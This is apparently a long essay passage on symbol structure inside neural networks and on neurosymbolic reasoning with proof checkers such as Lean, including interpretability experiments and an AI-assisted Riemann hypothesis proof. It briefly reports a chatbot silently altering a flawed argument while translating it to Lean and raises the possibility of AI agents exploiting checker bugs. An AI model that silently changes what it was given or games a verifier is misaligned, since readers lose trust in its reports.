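| Sentences with varied grammar | Usually above 50% | Higher, often by a wide margin |

Positions counted from both ends of the sentence were again the roles that worked best on the varied sentences. They did much better than grammatical roles, even when the separate transformer had to output a diagram of the sentence's grammar. The full stop seems to store mostly word order, so this result is evidence for roles and fillers but not for a linguistic grammar.

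It also doesn't show that a language model uses the information it stores at the full stop, because a newly trained network did the reconstruction. McCoy and colleagues addressed this with GPT-OSS-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has released. They gave it arithmetic problems, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of grammatical exercise, such as turning active sentences into passives. They replaced its vectors at every layer for the part of the prompt that varied between problems, then let the model produce the answer.

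In the most successful role scheme, each token's vector holds that token and all earlier ones, with task-specific roles such as "adjective of the object" or "second letter in list x". With vectors built this way, GPT-OSS did almost as well as with its own, and the largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Its normal accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and above 96% on the other tasks.

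However, the researchers wrote the programs that assign these roles. DISCOVER receives "clever" already labelled as an adjective of the subject, whereas GPT-OSS must infer this from the text. McCoy and colleagues liken their project to describing a finished feather rather than explaining how feathers grow.

### Moving an adjective from the doctor to the lawyer

If GPT-OSS represents "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as a sum of role-filler pairs, a researcher should be able to move "clever" by changing one pair:

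new vector = old vector − code(clever, subject's adjective) + code(clever, object's adjective)

The old vector comes from GPT-OSS and the two codes come from DISCOVER. The researchers make the change at every layer and at every token whose vector should contain "clever". GPT-OSS then behaves as if its input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, 100 times each, and the average success rate was 90.3%. The table gives some examples.

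| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number in a sum, so that −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Change which function a Python program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause ("who recommended the lawyer") in the same way | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase in the same way | 89.2% |

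The last three edits come from a task in which GPT-OSS rewrites past-tense sentences in the present tense. Moving a relative clause is the most demanding of the three because it can require a verb in the answer to change from singular to plural.

Editing only a word's own vector worked almost as well for replacing the word, but not for moving it, because later tokens also carry information about where the word belongs. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in its own vector and its position in the structure across the vectors of many tokens.

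McCoy and colleagues used passives and changes of tense to test whether the edits changed only a word's linear position in the sentence. Edits that matched a word's linear position but not its grammatical position mostly failed, though they worked 53% of the time in one set of sentences with relative clauses. GPT-OSS's codes are therefore sensitive to grammar, but more so in some constructions than in others.

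### Pairs that DISCOVER had never seen

So far, the network might still have unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this objection in 1988 with "John as lover" and "John as loved". Such a network would have no reusable parts, but DISCOVER could still fit its code by learning a separate vector for every pair of word and role.

McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out of DISCOVER's training. For example, the training data might omit the letter C in third position but include C elsewhere and other letters in third position. If the network combines letters and positions consistently, DISCOVER can infer the missing code. If the network instead has an unrelated vector for each pair, DISCOVER can do no better than assign the *n* leftover letters in a list to the *n* empty places at random. This is right with probability 1/n!, or one time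 in six for three missing pairs.

DISCOVER did clearly better than this on the full-stop vectors of all seven language models and on all the GPT-OSS tasks but arithmetic, five of the six. It also did better on every small network except the interleaving transformer. As a check, McCoy and colleagues applied the method to artificial systems whose codes they knew. It handled new pairs only when the system combined roles and fillers consistently.

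The networks had met these pairs in training, so the test examines how they store familiar combinations. It does not show that they could handle a word in a position where they had never encountered it, as the networks in COGS failed to do with "hedgehog". McCoy and colleagues suggest how a network could have well-organised codes and still fail. In an early system called word2vec, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to the vector for "queen". But word2vec is a lookup table, so if "queen" had never appeared in training, its vector would not have moved to the right place. A larger network might similarly organise the combinations it meets without learning a general way to encode new ones.

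### Three kinds of attention head

DISCOVER describes what is in a network's vectors but not how the network produces or uses them. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a mechanism in Llama3-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. They gave it the kind of pattern that Marcus used with infants, ABA or ABB, made from arbitrary tokens. For example, the prompt might contain:

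cup fox cup
pen tree pen
moon rope …

The answer is "moon", because the pattern is ABA. Llama got 95% of such problems right. Yang and colleagues argue that three kinds of attention head do most of the work:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, act at the third word of each complete example. At the second "cup" they attend to the first "cup". They mainly pass on where the matching word stood in its line and not which word it was. The result stands for "same as the first word", or variable A.
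2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third word of each complete example, where the earlier heads have left an A, and predict that A comes next.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the word that A stands for in the unfinished line and copy it, giving "moon".

A computer does something similar when it uses a variable's name to fetch its value from memory.

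To check that a head carries a variable and not a word, Yang and colleagues used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They need two prompts in which the same word plays different parts:

| | Complete examples | Unfinished line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (ABA) | cup fox cup, pen tree pen | moon rope | moon |
| Prompt 2 (ABB) | fox cup cup, tree pen pen | rope moon | moon |

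In both prompts, the complete examples end in the same words and the answer is the same, but "moon" is A in the first prompt and B in the second. Suppose we take a head's output from prompt 2 and insert it into prompt 1. If the output stands for the word "moon", the answer should not change. If it stands for B, the later heads should fetch the value of B in prompt 1, so the answer should become "rope", which is wrong for both prompts. Early and middle heads had this effect where Yang and colleagues expected it.

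The researchers test retrieval heads in the opposite way, keeping the pattern ABA and changing only the unfinished line, from "moon rope" to "rope moon". The variable is A in both cases, so only a head that carries the word itself can change the answer.

Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to almost zero. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model to have the same effect.

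This is good evidence that these heads matter, but calling their output a variable goes a little beyond what the experiment shows. With only two patterns, "the third word is A" is true exactly when "the pattern is ABA" is true, so a head could output a label for the pattern instead and give the same patching result. Yang and colleagues also found that the symbolic induction heads are largely the heads that produce *function vectors*, which represent the task a prompt demonstrates (the two scores had a correlation of 0.82). They take this to mean that function vectors can support symbolic computation, but it is equally consistent with the heads carrying a pattern label. A task with several variables whose values change independently would distinguish between these two interpretations.

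The variables are also not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues think this might help explain why the content of an argument can affect how well language models judge its logic.

### Data or architecture

Llama's training data is too large and varied to show why it developed these heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB problems with a single complete example. They found symbol abstraction heads in the first layer of their transformers, but not the other two kinds. Instead, the transformers stored the two words of the unfinished line in separate parts of the activation vector. The following layers rotated those parts, depending on the pattern, until the right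 word was where the output layer could read it.

To measure how abstract the first stage was, they averaged the activations at the third word separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts. Then they took a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the answer changes to the one the other pattern would give. It can be high only if the network represents the pattern in roughly the same way for different tokens.

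| What varied | Less diverse training | More diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Vocabulary, with two patterns | 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens that are always A or always B | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The networks with 200 examples failed to generalise. The network with 100 tokens and two patterns got new problems right even though its flip rate was only 5%. It had learned a different solution, apparently based on statistics about individual tokens.

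The rise from 5% to 95% may not come from the number of patterns alone, because the problems also differ in length. The ten patterns, such as ABABA and ABCCC, are five tokens long. Li and Webb also took these measurements when a network first became accurate. When they kept training the networks with small vocabularies, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. Low diversity therefore seems to delay this kind of structure more than it prevents it.

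Network size also mattered. With 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when it became accurate, and the rate took about 6.5 times as long to rise. A two-layer transformer with under 1% as many weights had reached 96% by the time it became accurate. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

They then removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols. One version had separate weights for each position in parts of the network. Another used the same vectors for queries, keys and values, so attention no longer separated the choice of positions from the content copied from them. Both had flip rates of 100%, and a version that computed attention differently averaged about 90%. A multilayer perceptron with no attention also reached 100% in each of five runs, though it needed about twice as many training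 steps as the transformer.

So attention is not necessary for this signature, and diverse data can produce it in quite different networks. But the design of Li and Webb's perceptron still helped. It used the same vector for a token at every position, and used those vectors again to choose its output. It could therefore apply what it learned about a token in one position when the token appeared in another. Marcus's binary-number network had to learn to copy the last digit separately from the others. The experiment shows that data matters more than attention does, but architecture may still matter.

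In their most impressive behavioural test, Li and Webb trained some networks with each token in only one role, always A or always B, and then reversed the roles. Networks with a small vocabulary failed, but with 10,000 tokens both the transformer and the perceptron did well. On Hadley's scale this is strong systematicity without nesting. A large vocabulary presumably makes it harder to learn the answer token by token than to learn the relation between positions. Meta-learning for compositionality relies on a similar pressure when it changes word meanings in every episode.

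### Learning to follow variables in a program

ABA problems need at most two variables. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, gave a small transformer programs in which one variable can take its value from another:

b = 8
q = b
z = q
What is z?

The real programs have 17 lines, including assignments irrelevant to the question, and the answer can be up to four steps away. Wu and colleagues recorded how the network changed as it trained on 450,000 programs.

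For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and about 12% of its answers were right. Then it began to give the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second. This raised its accuracy to 56%, because long chains of assignments often start near the top. Much later, it learned to follow the chain, and its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

To see how the trained network did this, Wu and colleagues changed the 8 to another digit and patched activations from the changed program into the original. In the middle layers, the digit's value moves along the chain, from the 8 in the first line to the *b* in "q = b" and then to the *q* in "z = q". One attention head takes part in two successive steps, which suggests that the network reuses some components across steps.

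The network also stores names and values separately at these positions. Wu and colleagues found 10 dimensions of the activation vector that carry the digit and 26 that carry the variable's name. Swapping only the digit's dimensions between two programs changed the answer as expected 92% of the time, and swapping only the name's dimensions did so 87%. This is close to the classical idea of variable binding, in which a system can replace a value without changing the name.

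The early guess persisted. When the answer is on the first line, the first layers still move the digit directly to the end of the program, bypassing the chain. Patching this direct route changed the answer in over 80% of such programs throughout training. The finished network thus has both a general procedure and a shortcut, and its near-perfect accuracy does not reveal the shortcut. The account is also incomplete for the longest chains, where patching does not trace the digit past the second link.

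Language models trained on ordinary text have a simpler way of binding. According to Wu and colleagues, Feng and Steinhardt found it in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families. Given "Alice is friendly and Bob is tall", a model adds one vector, a *binding ID*, to its representations of "Alice" and "friendly", and a different vector to its representations of "Bob" and "tall". To answer a question about Bob, it finds Bob's ID and retrieves the attribute with the same ID. Binding IDs from one task also work in another, so they do not seem to be tied to particular words.

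Adding tags would not solve the binding problem if the model then summed everything into one vector, but a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. It may therefore need multiplicative binding only where one vector must hold several pairs, as the vector for a full stop does.

Li and Webb trained networks on a version of this task and again found that varied data mattered. Swapping the average IDs changed the answer every time when tokens could be either names or attributes, but only 44% of the time when each token was always one or the other. A multilayer perceptron also reached 100%. These results are harder to explain by a label for the whole pattern, because the network has to keep two pairs apart at once.

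### Does a good approximation make a network symbolic?

In the tasks McCoy and colleagues studied, the role-filler description identifies something that affects the network's behaviour, so symbols are more than a convenient way to describe what the network does. The description can be used to predict the codes for new pairs, and which change to a vector would move "clever" to another noun. A big enough table could describe any set of vectors, but it would not predict cases it did not contain.

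A good fit does not identify the code uniquely. If a network records only positions from the left, a formula that uses positions from both ends will still fit it perfectly and ignore the extra information. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and add that all the main vector symbolic architectures, including Plate's holographic codes, are special cases of their formula. They can therefore claim that a network uses some role-filler code, but not that it uses exactly the roles they chose or that it ever computes a tensor product.

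These findings also call for caution because researchers choose the roles, the tasks and the edits, which makes them more likely to find what they are looking for. A blog post, *The Systematicity Challenge, Symbols, and Emergence in Connectionist Networks*, suggests that research into the internal workings of networks partly reflects a desire to find symbols there. The most valuable results therefore come from tests that can easily fail, such as the one with unseen pairs, which failed on arithmetic.

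Whether the networks *implement* a symbol system is a further question. Strict implementation would require every state and step of the symbol system to correspond to a state and step of the network. If we changed a symbol in the description and made the matching change in the network, the two would always continue to agree. McCoy and colleagues ran this kind of test on representations of the input, and it succeeded about nine times in ten. They did not test the steps by which GPT-OSS gets from the input to the answer. Yang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues studied such steps, but only in very narrow tasks.

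McCoy and colleagues favour a position from Smolensky's 1988 paper that they call *limitivism*. It holds that a network would become a symbol system in some limit, such as unlimited training or perfect precision, but that any real network only comes close. Rumelhart and McClelland compared this relation to the one between Newtonian mechanics and quantum theory. McCoy and colleagues reject both the view that networks make symbols unnecessary and the view that they merely implement symbols.

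McCoy and colleagues' most direct evidence for limitivism is the result with full stops. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the separate transformer reconstructed 71% of the varied sentences from the real vectors but 96% from DISCOVER's, although it had trained only on the real ones. The researchers conclude that the real vectors have a noisy symbolic structure and that DISCOVER produces a clean version. But a full stop's vector also has to help the model predict the next word. Information for that purpose would look like noise to a network trained only to reconstruct the previous sentence, even if the symbolic part were exact. The 90.3% success rate for edits is also ambiguous, because an edit can fail if the researchers chose slightly wrong roles.

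Griffiths, McCoy, Webb and colleagues say the field still needs a theory of when one system implements another. They also warn that the mechanisms researchers find are often brittle. One well-known group of attention heads completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to …", but it stops working after small changes to the grammar. If the heads in Llama are similarly brittle, Yang and colleagues have explained how Llama solves one kind of puzzle, but not how it handles variables in general.

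These experiments do not show that the networks meet Newell and Simon's full definition of a symbol system. The researchers, not the networks, modified the expressions, and the networks' capacity may be quite limited. Wu and colleagues' network follows at most four assignments, and it uses later layers for later links. A conventional program would repeat the same instruction for each link, but a network that works like this would eventually run out of layers unless it could write down intermediate results and read them again.

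A network's errors are probably the best evidence for deciding between these views. If the errors were random, a symbolic description with some noise would be nearly complete, but if they depended on which words appeared or how common they were, the description would be missing something that affects the answer. The traces of individual words in Llama's variables and the surviving shortcut in Wu and colleagues' network both suggest the second possibility. McCoy and colleagues think the departures from symbols may be useful, for example in combining strict rules with the statistical patterns of language, but they leave this to later work.

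A sceptic about symbols could also object to the choice of tasks. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a short symbolic program could solve all of them perfectly. Someone who thinks symbols roughly summarise what networks do would expect the summary to be most accurate on such tasks. Ordinary language is a harder test, because purely symbolic programs have failed to handle its idioms, half-regular verbs and shades of meaning.

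Yang and colleagues see their results as partly vindicating Fodor and Pylyshyn, because networks seem to acquire abstract reasoning by developing their own symbol processing. They also see the results as evidence against the claim that such processing has to be innate. The second conclusion is better supported, since finding symbol structure in a successful network does not show that its success depends on that structure. Li and Webb's small-vocabulary networks come closest to testing this dependence. They solved new problems of the familiar kind with almost no sign of abstract variables, but failed when tokens that had fixed roles in training swapped those roles.

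## Exact reasoning, proof checkers and program search

Researchers have so far shown only approximate symbol structure inside trained networks. McCoy and colleagues' edits worked about nine times in ten, which is good for a single edit, but a proof with an error in every tenth step would be invalid. Many critics of neural networks therefore base their case on long chains of exact reasoning. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus reject the idea that scaling up networks is all AI needs, and they count reliable symbolic reasoning among the remaining difficulties.

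### How errors compound

A long derivation is correct only if every step is correct. A program that follows explicit rules applies them in the same way at step 1,000 as at step 1. A network that has learned an approximation of the rules gets some share of the steps wrong. If it is right with probability *p* at each step, independently of the others, then

chance that all n steps are right = pⁿ

If errors are independent, a network that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To get 99% of its 100-step derivations right, it would have to be right 99.99% of the time at each step.

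This calculation assumes that nothing catches the mistakes. Suppose instead that a program can tell a right step from a wrong one, and the network tries again whenever the program finds an error. The table shows how many steps the network then writes, on average, before it has a correct chain, with p = 0.99 in every case.

| Length of chain | Correct without checking | Steps written if the program checks only the finished chain | Steps written if it checks every step |
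|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 273 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23 million | 1,010 |

Checking only the finished chain wastes hundreds of good steps whenever one is bad. Checking every step almost entirely avoids this waste and requires one extra attempt per hundred steps.

Real checkers may be less reliable than this. If the checker misses a tenth of the errors, about one accepted step in a thousand is wrong, and a 100-step chain is correct 90% of the time. Real errors are also not independent. A network that has learned a rule incorrectly may repeat the same mistake on every attempt, and the checker can then prevent a false conclusion without helping the network reach a true one.

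An unchecked error is not always fatal. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians' own proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Readers can usually repair them.

The argument shows that long exact reasoning needs something that catches errors. It does not show that this checker must be inside the network or symbolic, although a second network in that role will also make errors.

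### Checking every step of a puzzle

In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried step-by-step checking on logic grid puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who owns which pet, who drinks what and so on. Claude Haiku, a small language model, makes one claim at a time, for example that Alice has the cat. A conventional program keeps a grid of the remaining possibilities. It rejects any claim that contradicts the grid and reports the contradiction to the model. Otherwise it crosses out whatever the claim excludes, such as anyone else having the cat. In a second version, the program also gives a hint by pointing to the undecided cell with the fewest options left.

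| Method | Puzzles solved, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Reason step by step, unaided | 0 |
| Answer at once | 2 |
| Answer, then recheck the answer | 5 |
| Translate the whole puzzle into code for a solver | 0 |
| Program checks each step | 12 |
| Program checks each step and gives hints | 14 |

The full system solved 97% of 35 puzzles selected from a public benchmark of 1,000, while the unaided model solved none. In one example, the unaided model's reasoning correctly identified Adam as the engineer, but its final answer listed him as the teacher.

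The zeros may make the contrast look larger than it is. Oddly, reasoning step by step did worse than answering at once, even on the four easiest puzzles. Usmanova and colleagues also say their comparison figures for a larger model need re-evaluation with a corrected program for reading the answers, so some of the small model's failures might have a similar cause.

Their most interesting result does not fit the compounding argument very well. The model scored 100% with hints alone but only 72% with checking alone. The symbolic program helped mainly by showing the model which question to tackle next, and with that hint the model rarely made a wrong deduction. As a checker, though, the program accepted any claim that was consistent with earlier ones, whether or not the claim followed from the clues. The unaided model also solved all eight arithmetic word problems, where each result leads straight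 to the next.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the same issue famous with an older puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. The solver has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Language models solved the puzzle with a few disks but failed completely with more.

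In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus recalls reading this as proof that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms, and that success with four disks can fool people into thinking a model has found a general solution. He dismisses the replies, the most widely shared of which, *The illusion of the illusion*, turned out to be an AI-generated joke full of errors.

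A better reply is that the long versions mostly test whether a model can write out many moves without a slip. Ten disks need 1,023 moves. A model that knew the procedure and got 99.9% of its moves right would finish without an error only 36% of the time, and at 99% it would almost never finish. The breakdown therefore matches the compounding formula and does not show that the model lacks the procedure. A model can also avoid the long chain by writing a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. Marcus could accept this, since he recommends running programs. The disagreement is over whether a model that does so deserves the credit for the answer, and it has since moved to mathematics.

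### The same puzzle with a robot

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) turned the Tower of Hanoi into a task for robots, with blocks in place of disks. They compared two vision-language-action models (VLAs) with a hybrid system. A VLA is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In the hybrid, a symbolic planner works out the order of the moves and a trained controller carries them out.

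| Puzzle | Hybrid | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Three blocks (7 moves) | 95% | 34% |
| Four blocks (15 moves), not seen in training | 78% | 0% |

The compounding formula explains only part of the drop from three blocks to four. If every move were equally likely to succeed, a VLA that completes 34% of the 7-move puzzles would complete about 10% of the 15-move ones, and the hybrid would complete about 90%. Both did worse, so the fourth block probably added difficulty beyond the extra moves. For the hybrid, that difficulty is more likely in moving the blocks than in planning, because a correct planner handles four blocks as easily as three.

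Duggan and colleagues report that training the VLA also took nearly 100 times as much energy as training the hybrid. According to AlgeriaTech, a news site, the hybrid used 5% of the VLA's energy when running and trained in 34 minutes, while the VLA took more than 36 hours. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* presents this as a step towards AI systems that use 100 times less energy. That goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from one puzzle and a hybrid that Marcus concedes was purpose-built.

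Low VLA scores can also improve with further training. In *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026), additional training by trial and error raised a VLA from 17.3% to 97.6% on LIBERO-Long, a set of long manipulation tasks. These tasks don't require an exact recursive plan as the Tower of Hanoi does, so the result doesn't show that a VLA could match the planner on that puzzle. But it suggests that Duggan and colleagues' comparison depends considerably on how they trained the VLAs.

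*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) applies a similar division of labour to simulated household chores. A network identifies the few facts in its surroundings that matter to the task and encodes them as a formal planning problem, and a symbolic search then finds the actions. This method scored 94.5–99.5% in one simulator and 90.3–97.8% in another, far above the same networks acting directly. The network has to get only a small number of facts right, and no longer has to track everything through a long series of actions.

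### Olympiad problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combines a neural language model with a symbolic deduction engine. The engine applies fixed rules to derive everything it can from the known facts about a figure. If this does not reach the desired conclusion, the language model adds something to the figure, such as a point or a line, and the engine runs again. For example, suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. The language model might add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine can deduce that they are congruent and that the angles at B and C are equal.

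This arrangement works well with an unreliable network. The network only adds points and lines, and the engine makes all the deductions, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof.

AlphaProof, from the same company, worked in Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every proof. AlphaProof's language model guided a search through a tree of possible proof steps, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. After people translated the problems into Lean by hand, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus,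 2024) presents both systems as support for the neurosymbolic side of the debate.

A year later, several language models reached gold-medal level while reasoning entirely in ordinary language. Infinite Faculty's 2026 essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that this shows the systems improved when their designers removed the strict symbolic structure. The results show that olympiad-level proofs don't require a formal checker at every step. But the 2025 models were also a year more advanced and faced different problems, so the improvement may not have come from removing Lean.

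### Open problems and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2026 AI systems began to settle questions that mathematicians had left open for decades. Infinite Faculty describes a case in which a language model found a tweet-length counterexample to the nearly 90-year-old Jacobian conjecture. Compounding errors that the model makes along the way hardly matter for a result like this, because anyone can check the final formula with a short calculation.

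For long proofs, AI developers have increasingly used Lean. When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September, it had formulated the results fully in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean also played a major role in the rival project of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code and the other 400 or so with none. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), authors have since retracted three of the papers without code because of a sign error. Nobody knows how many errors remain in the others.

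The main case is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on one line in the complex plane, which gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no accompanying paper.

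The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes one of the independent checks. The results depend on 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and proved statements) and on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Lean's kernel and a second, independently written checker accepted all of the declarations.

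Even small error rates compound over this many declarations. If each declaration had a one-in-100,000 chance of containing an error, the chance that all of them were correct would be less than one in a million. Mathematicians would not accept an unchecked proof of this length, whether a network or a person wrote it.

The proof was longer than it needed to be. Alpöge first wrote that it would fill over 250,000 pages on paper. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called that figure a joke, put the length at about 60,000 pages and guessed that most of the material was unnecessary. A shortened version followed within days. The minimum number of steps is unknown and could be far smaller than 1.5 million.

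It is also unclear exactly how Claude and Alpöge found the proof. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, notes that Anthropic has not released the full logs, but thinks that Lean helped a great deal because it lets a system try many approaches and keep only the intermediate results that hold up. This is step-by-step checking in which each step is a proved result. It would also explain how an unreliable process could produce a proof of this size. The published code contains only the attempts that passed the check, and a very large number must have failed.

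### What a checked proof certifies

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but it cannot check that the statement is the one people intended. Xena gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The false statement still compiles, and Lean would reject only an attempted proof of it.

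The mistake is easy to spot here because the statement takes two lines, but other statements can depend on long definitions. In October the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of code, and Xena reports not yet having met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions carefully. Xena suggests that the proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

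Of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, about 38 come with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these papers states the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily think it did.

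The Riemann proof avoids this problem. Its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

Even with the right statement, a valid Lean proof doesn't show that an accompanying written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument incorrectly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof.

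Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one point the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the nearest Lean result needs five. The Lean code does prove the theorem, but they argue that readers have to check the written proof separately. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They also argue that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation, because resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve.

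The checker can also have bugs. AI systems are good at finding them, and in August 2026 they helped expose several in Lean's kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the additional checkers that Lean has included since October. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, as long as standard set theory is consistent and the computer runs the code correctly. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

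The guarantee is very strong but narrow. A network that cannot be relied on to reason exactly can still produce an exact result if people have written down the right question.

### Who or what deserves the credit

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that many people have misread it. He thinks current AI could not have done it alone, because the proof needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had built up over years. Few other fields have anything comparable, so Marcus expects the method to be of little use in business or biology, where nobody can check an answer formally.

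Infinite Faculty's essay, which predates the Riemann proof, takes the opposite view of earlier results. It argues that symbol systems are tools that an intelligent system uses and "not the intelligence itself". People are good at seeing patterns and bad at formal logic, so they write symbols down and work on them outside their heads. With practice they can do some of this mentally, but never perfectly. When the author taught people some elementary group theory through examples, their answers to formal questions were close to chance. Professional mathematicians make mistakes too, which would be surprising if human thought ran on exact rules. On this view, a language model that writes equations or runs a proof checker is doing what people do, and the ability that matters is seeing which path might lead to a solution.

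Marcus's argument is mostly about what the result required, and Infinite Faculty's is mostly about where the ideas came from. Both could be right if a network produced the ideas but could not have turned them into a reliable proof without Lean.

Alpöge's own note on the work, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), fits this reading. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right setting for trying them on the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. His main example is Claude's suggestion of how many times to repeat a key construction, a choice he expected to astonish other mathematicians. He does not credit Lean with any ideas in this note. Marcus's description of Lean as a "solving system" is a little misleading, because Lean can fill in routine steps automatically,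 but someone or something else has to decide what to prove.

In an earlier case, too, formal checking confirmed a discovery that Claude had already made. Before the full proof, Claude had made progress on a related question about the zeta function, though Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* stressed that this brought the Riemann hypothesis no closer to being solved. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write up its findings as a paper, and that a Lean version was produced while mathematicians were examining them.

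Marcus's claim about human guidance is better supported, at least for the Riemann hypothesis. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Expert guidance may be necessary only for the hardest problems, and which problems need it is changing quickly.

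To find out how much Lean contributes, researchers would have to give the same model the same open problems, with the same computing budget and human help, and vary only the tools. They would also have to score the main ideas separately from the finished proofs.

| Condition | What it would test |
|---|---|
| No formal tools | Whether the network can keep errors under control by itself |
| Lean for the finished proof only | Whether checking matters during the search or just at the end |
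| Lean after every intermediate result | How much step-by-step checking adds |
| The same, but without Mathlib | How much depends on mathematics that people have already formalised |
| A conventional search program with Lean and Mathlib, and no network | Whether symbols could find the ideas by themselves |

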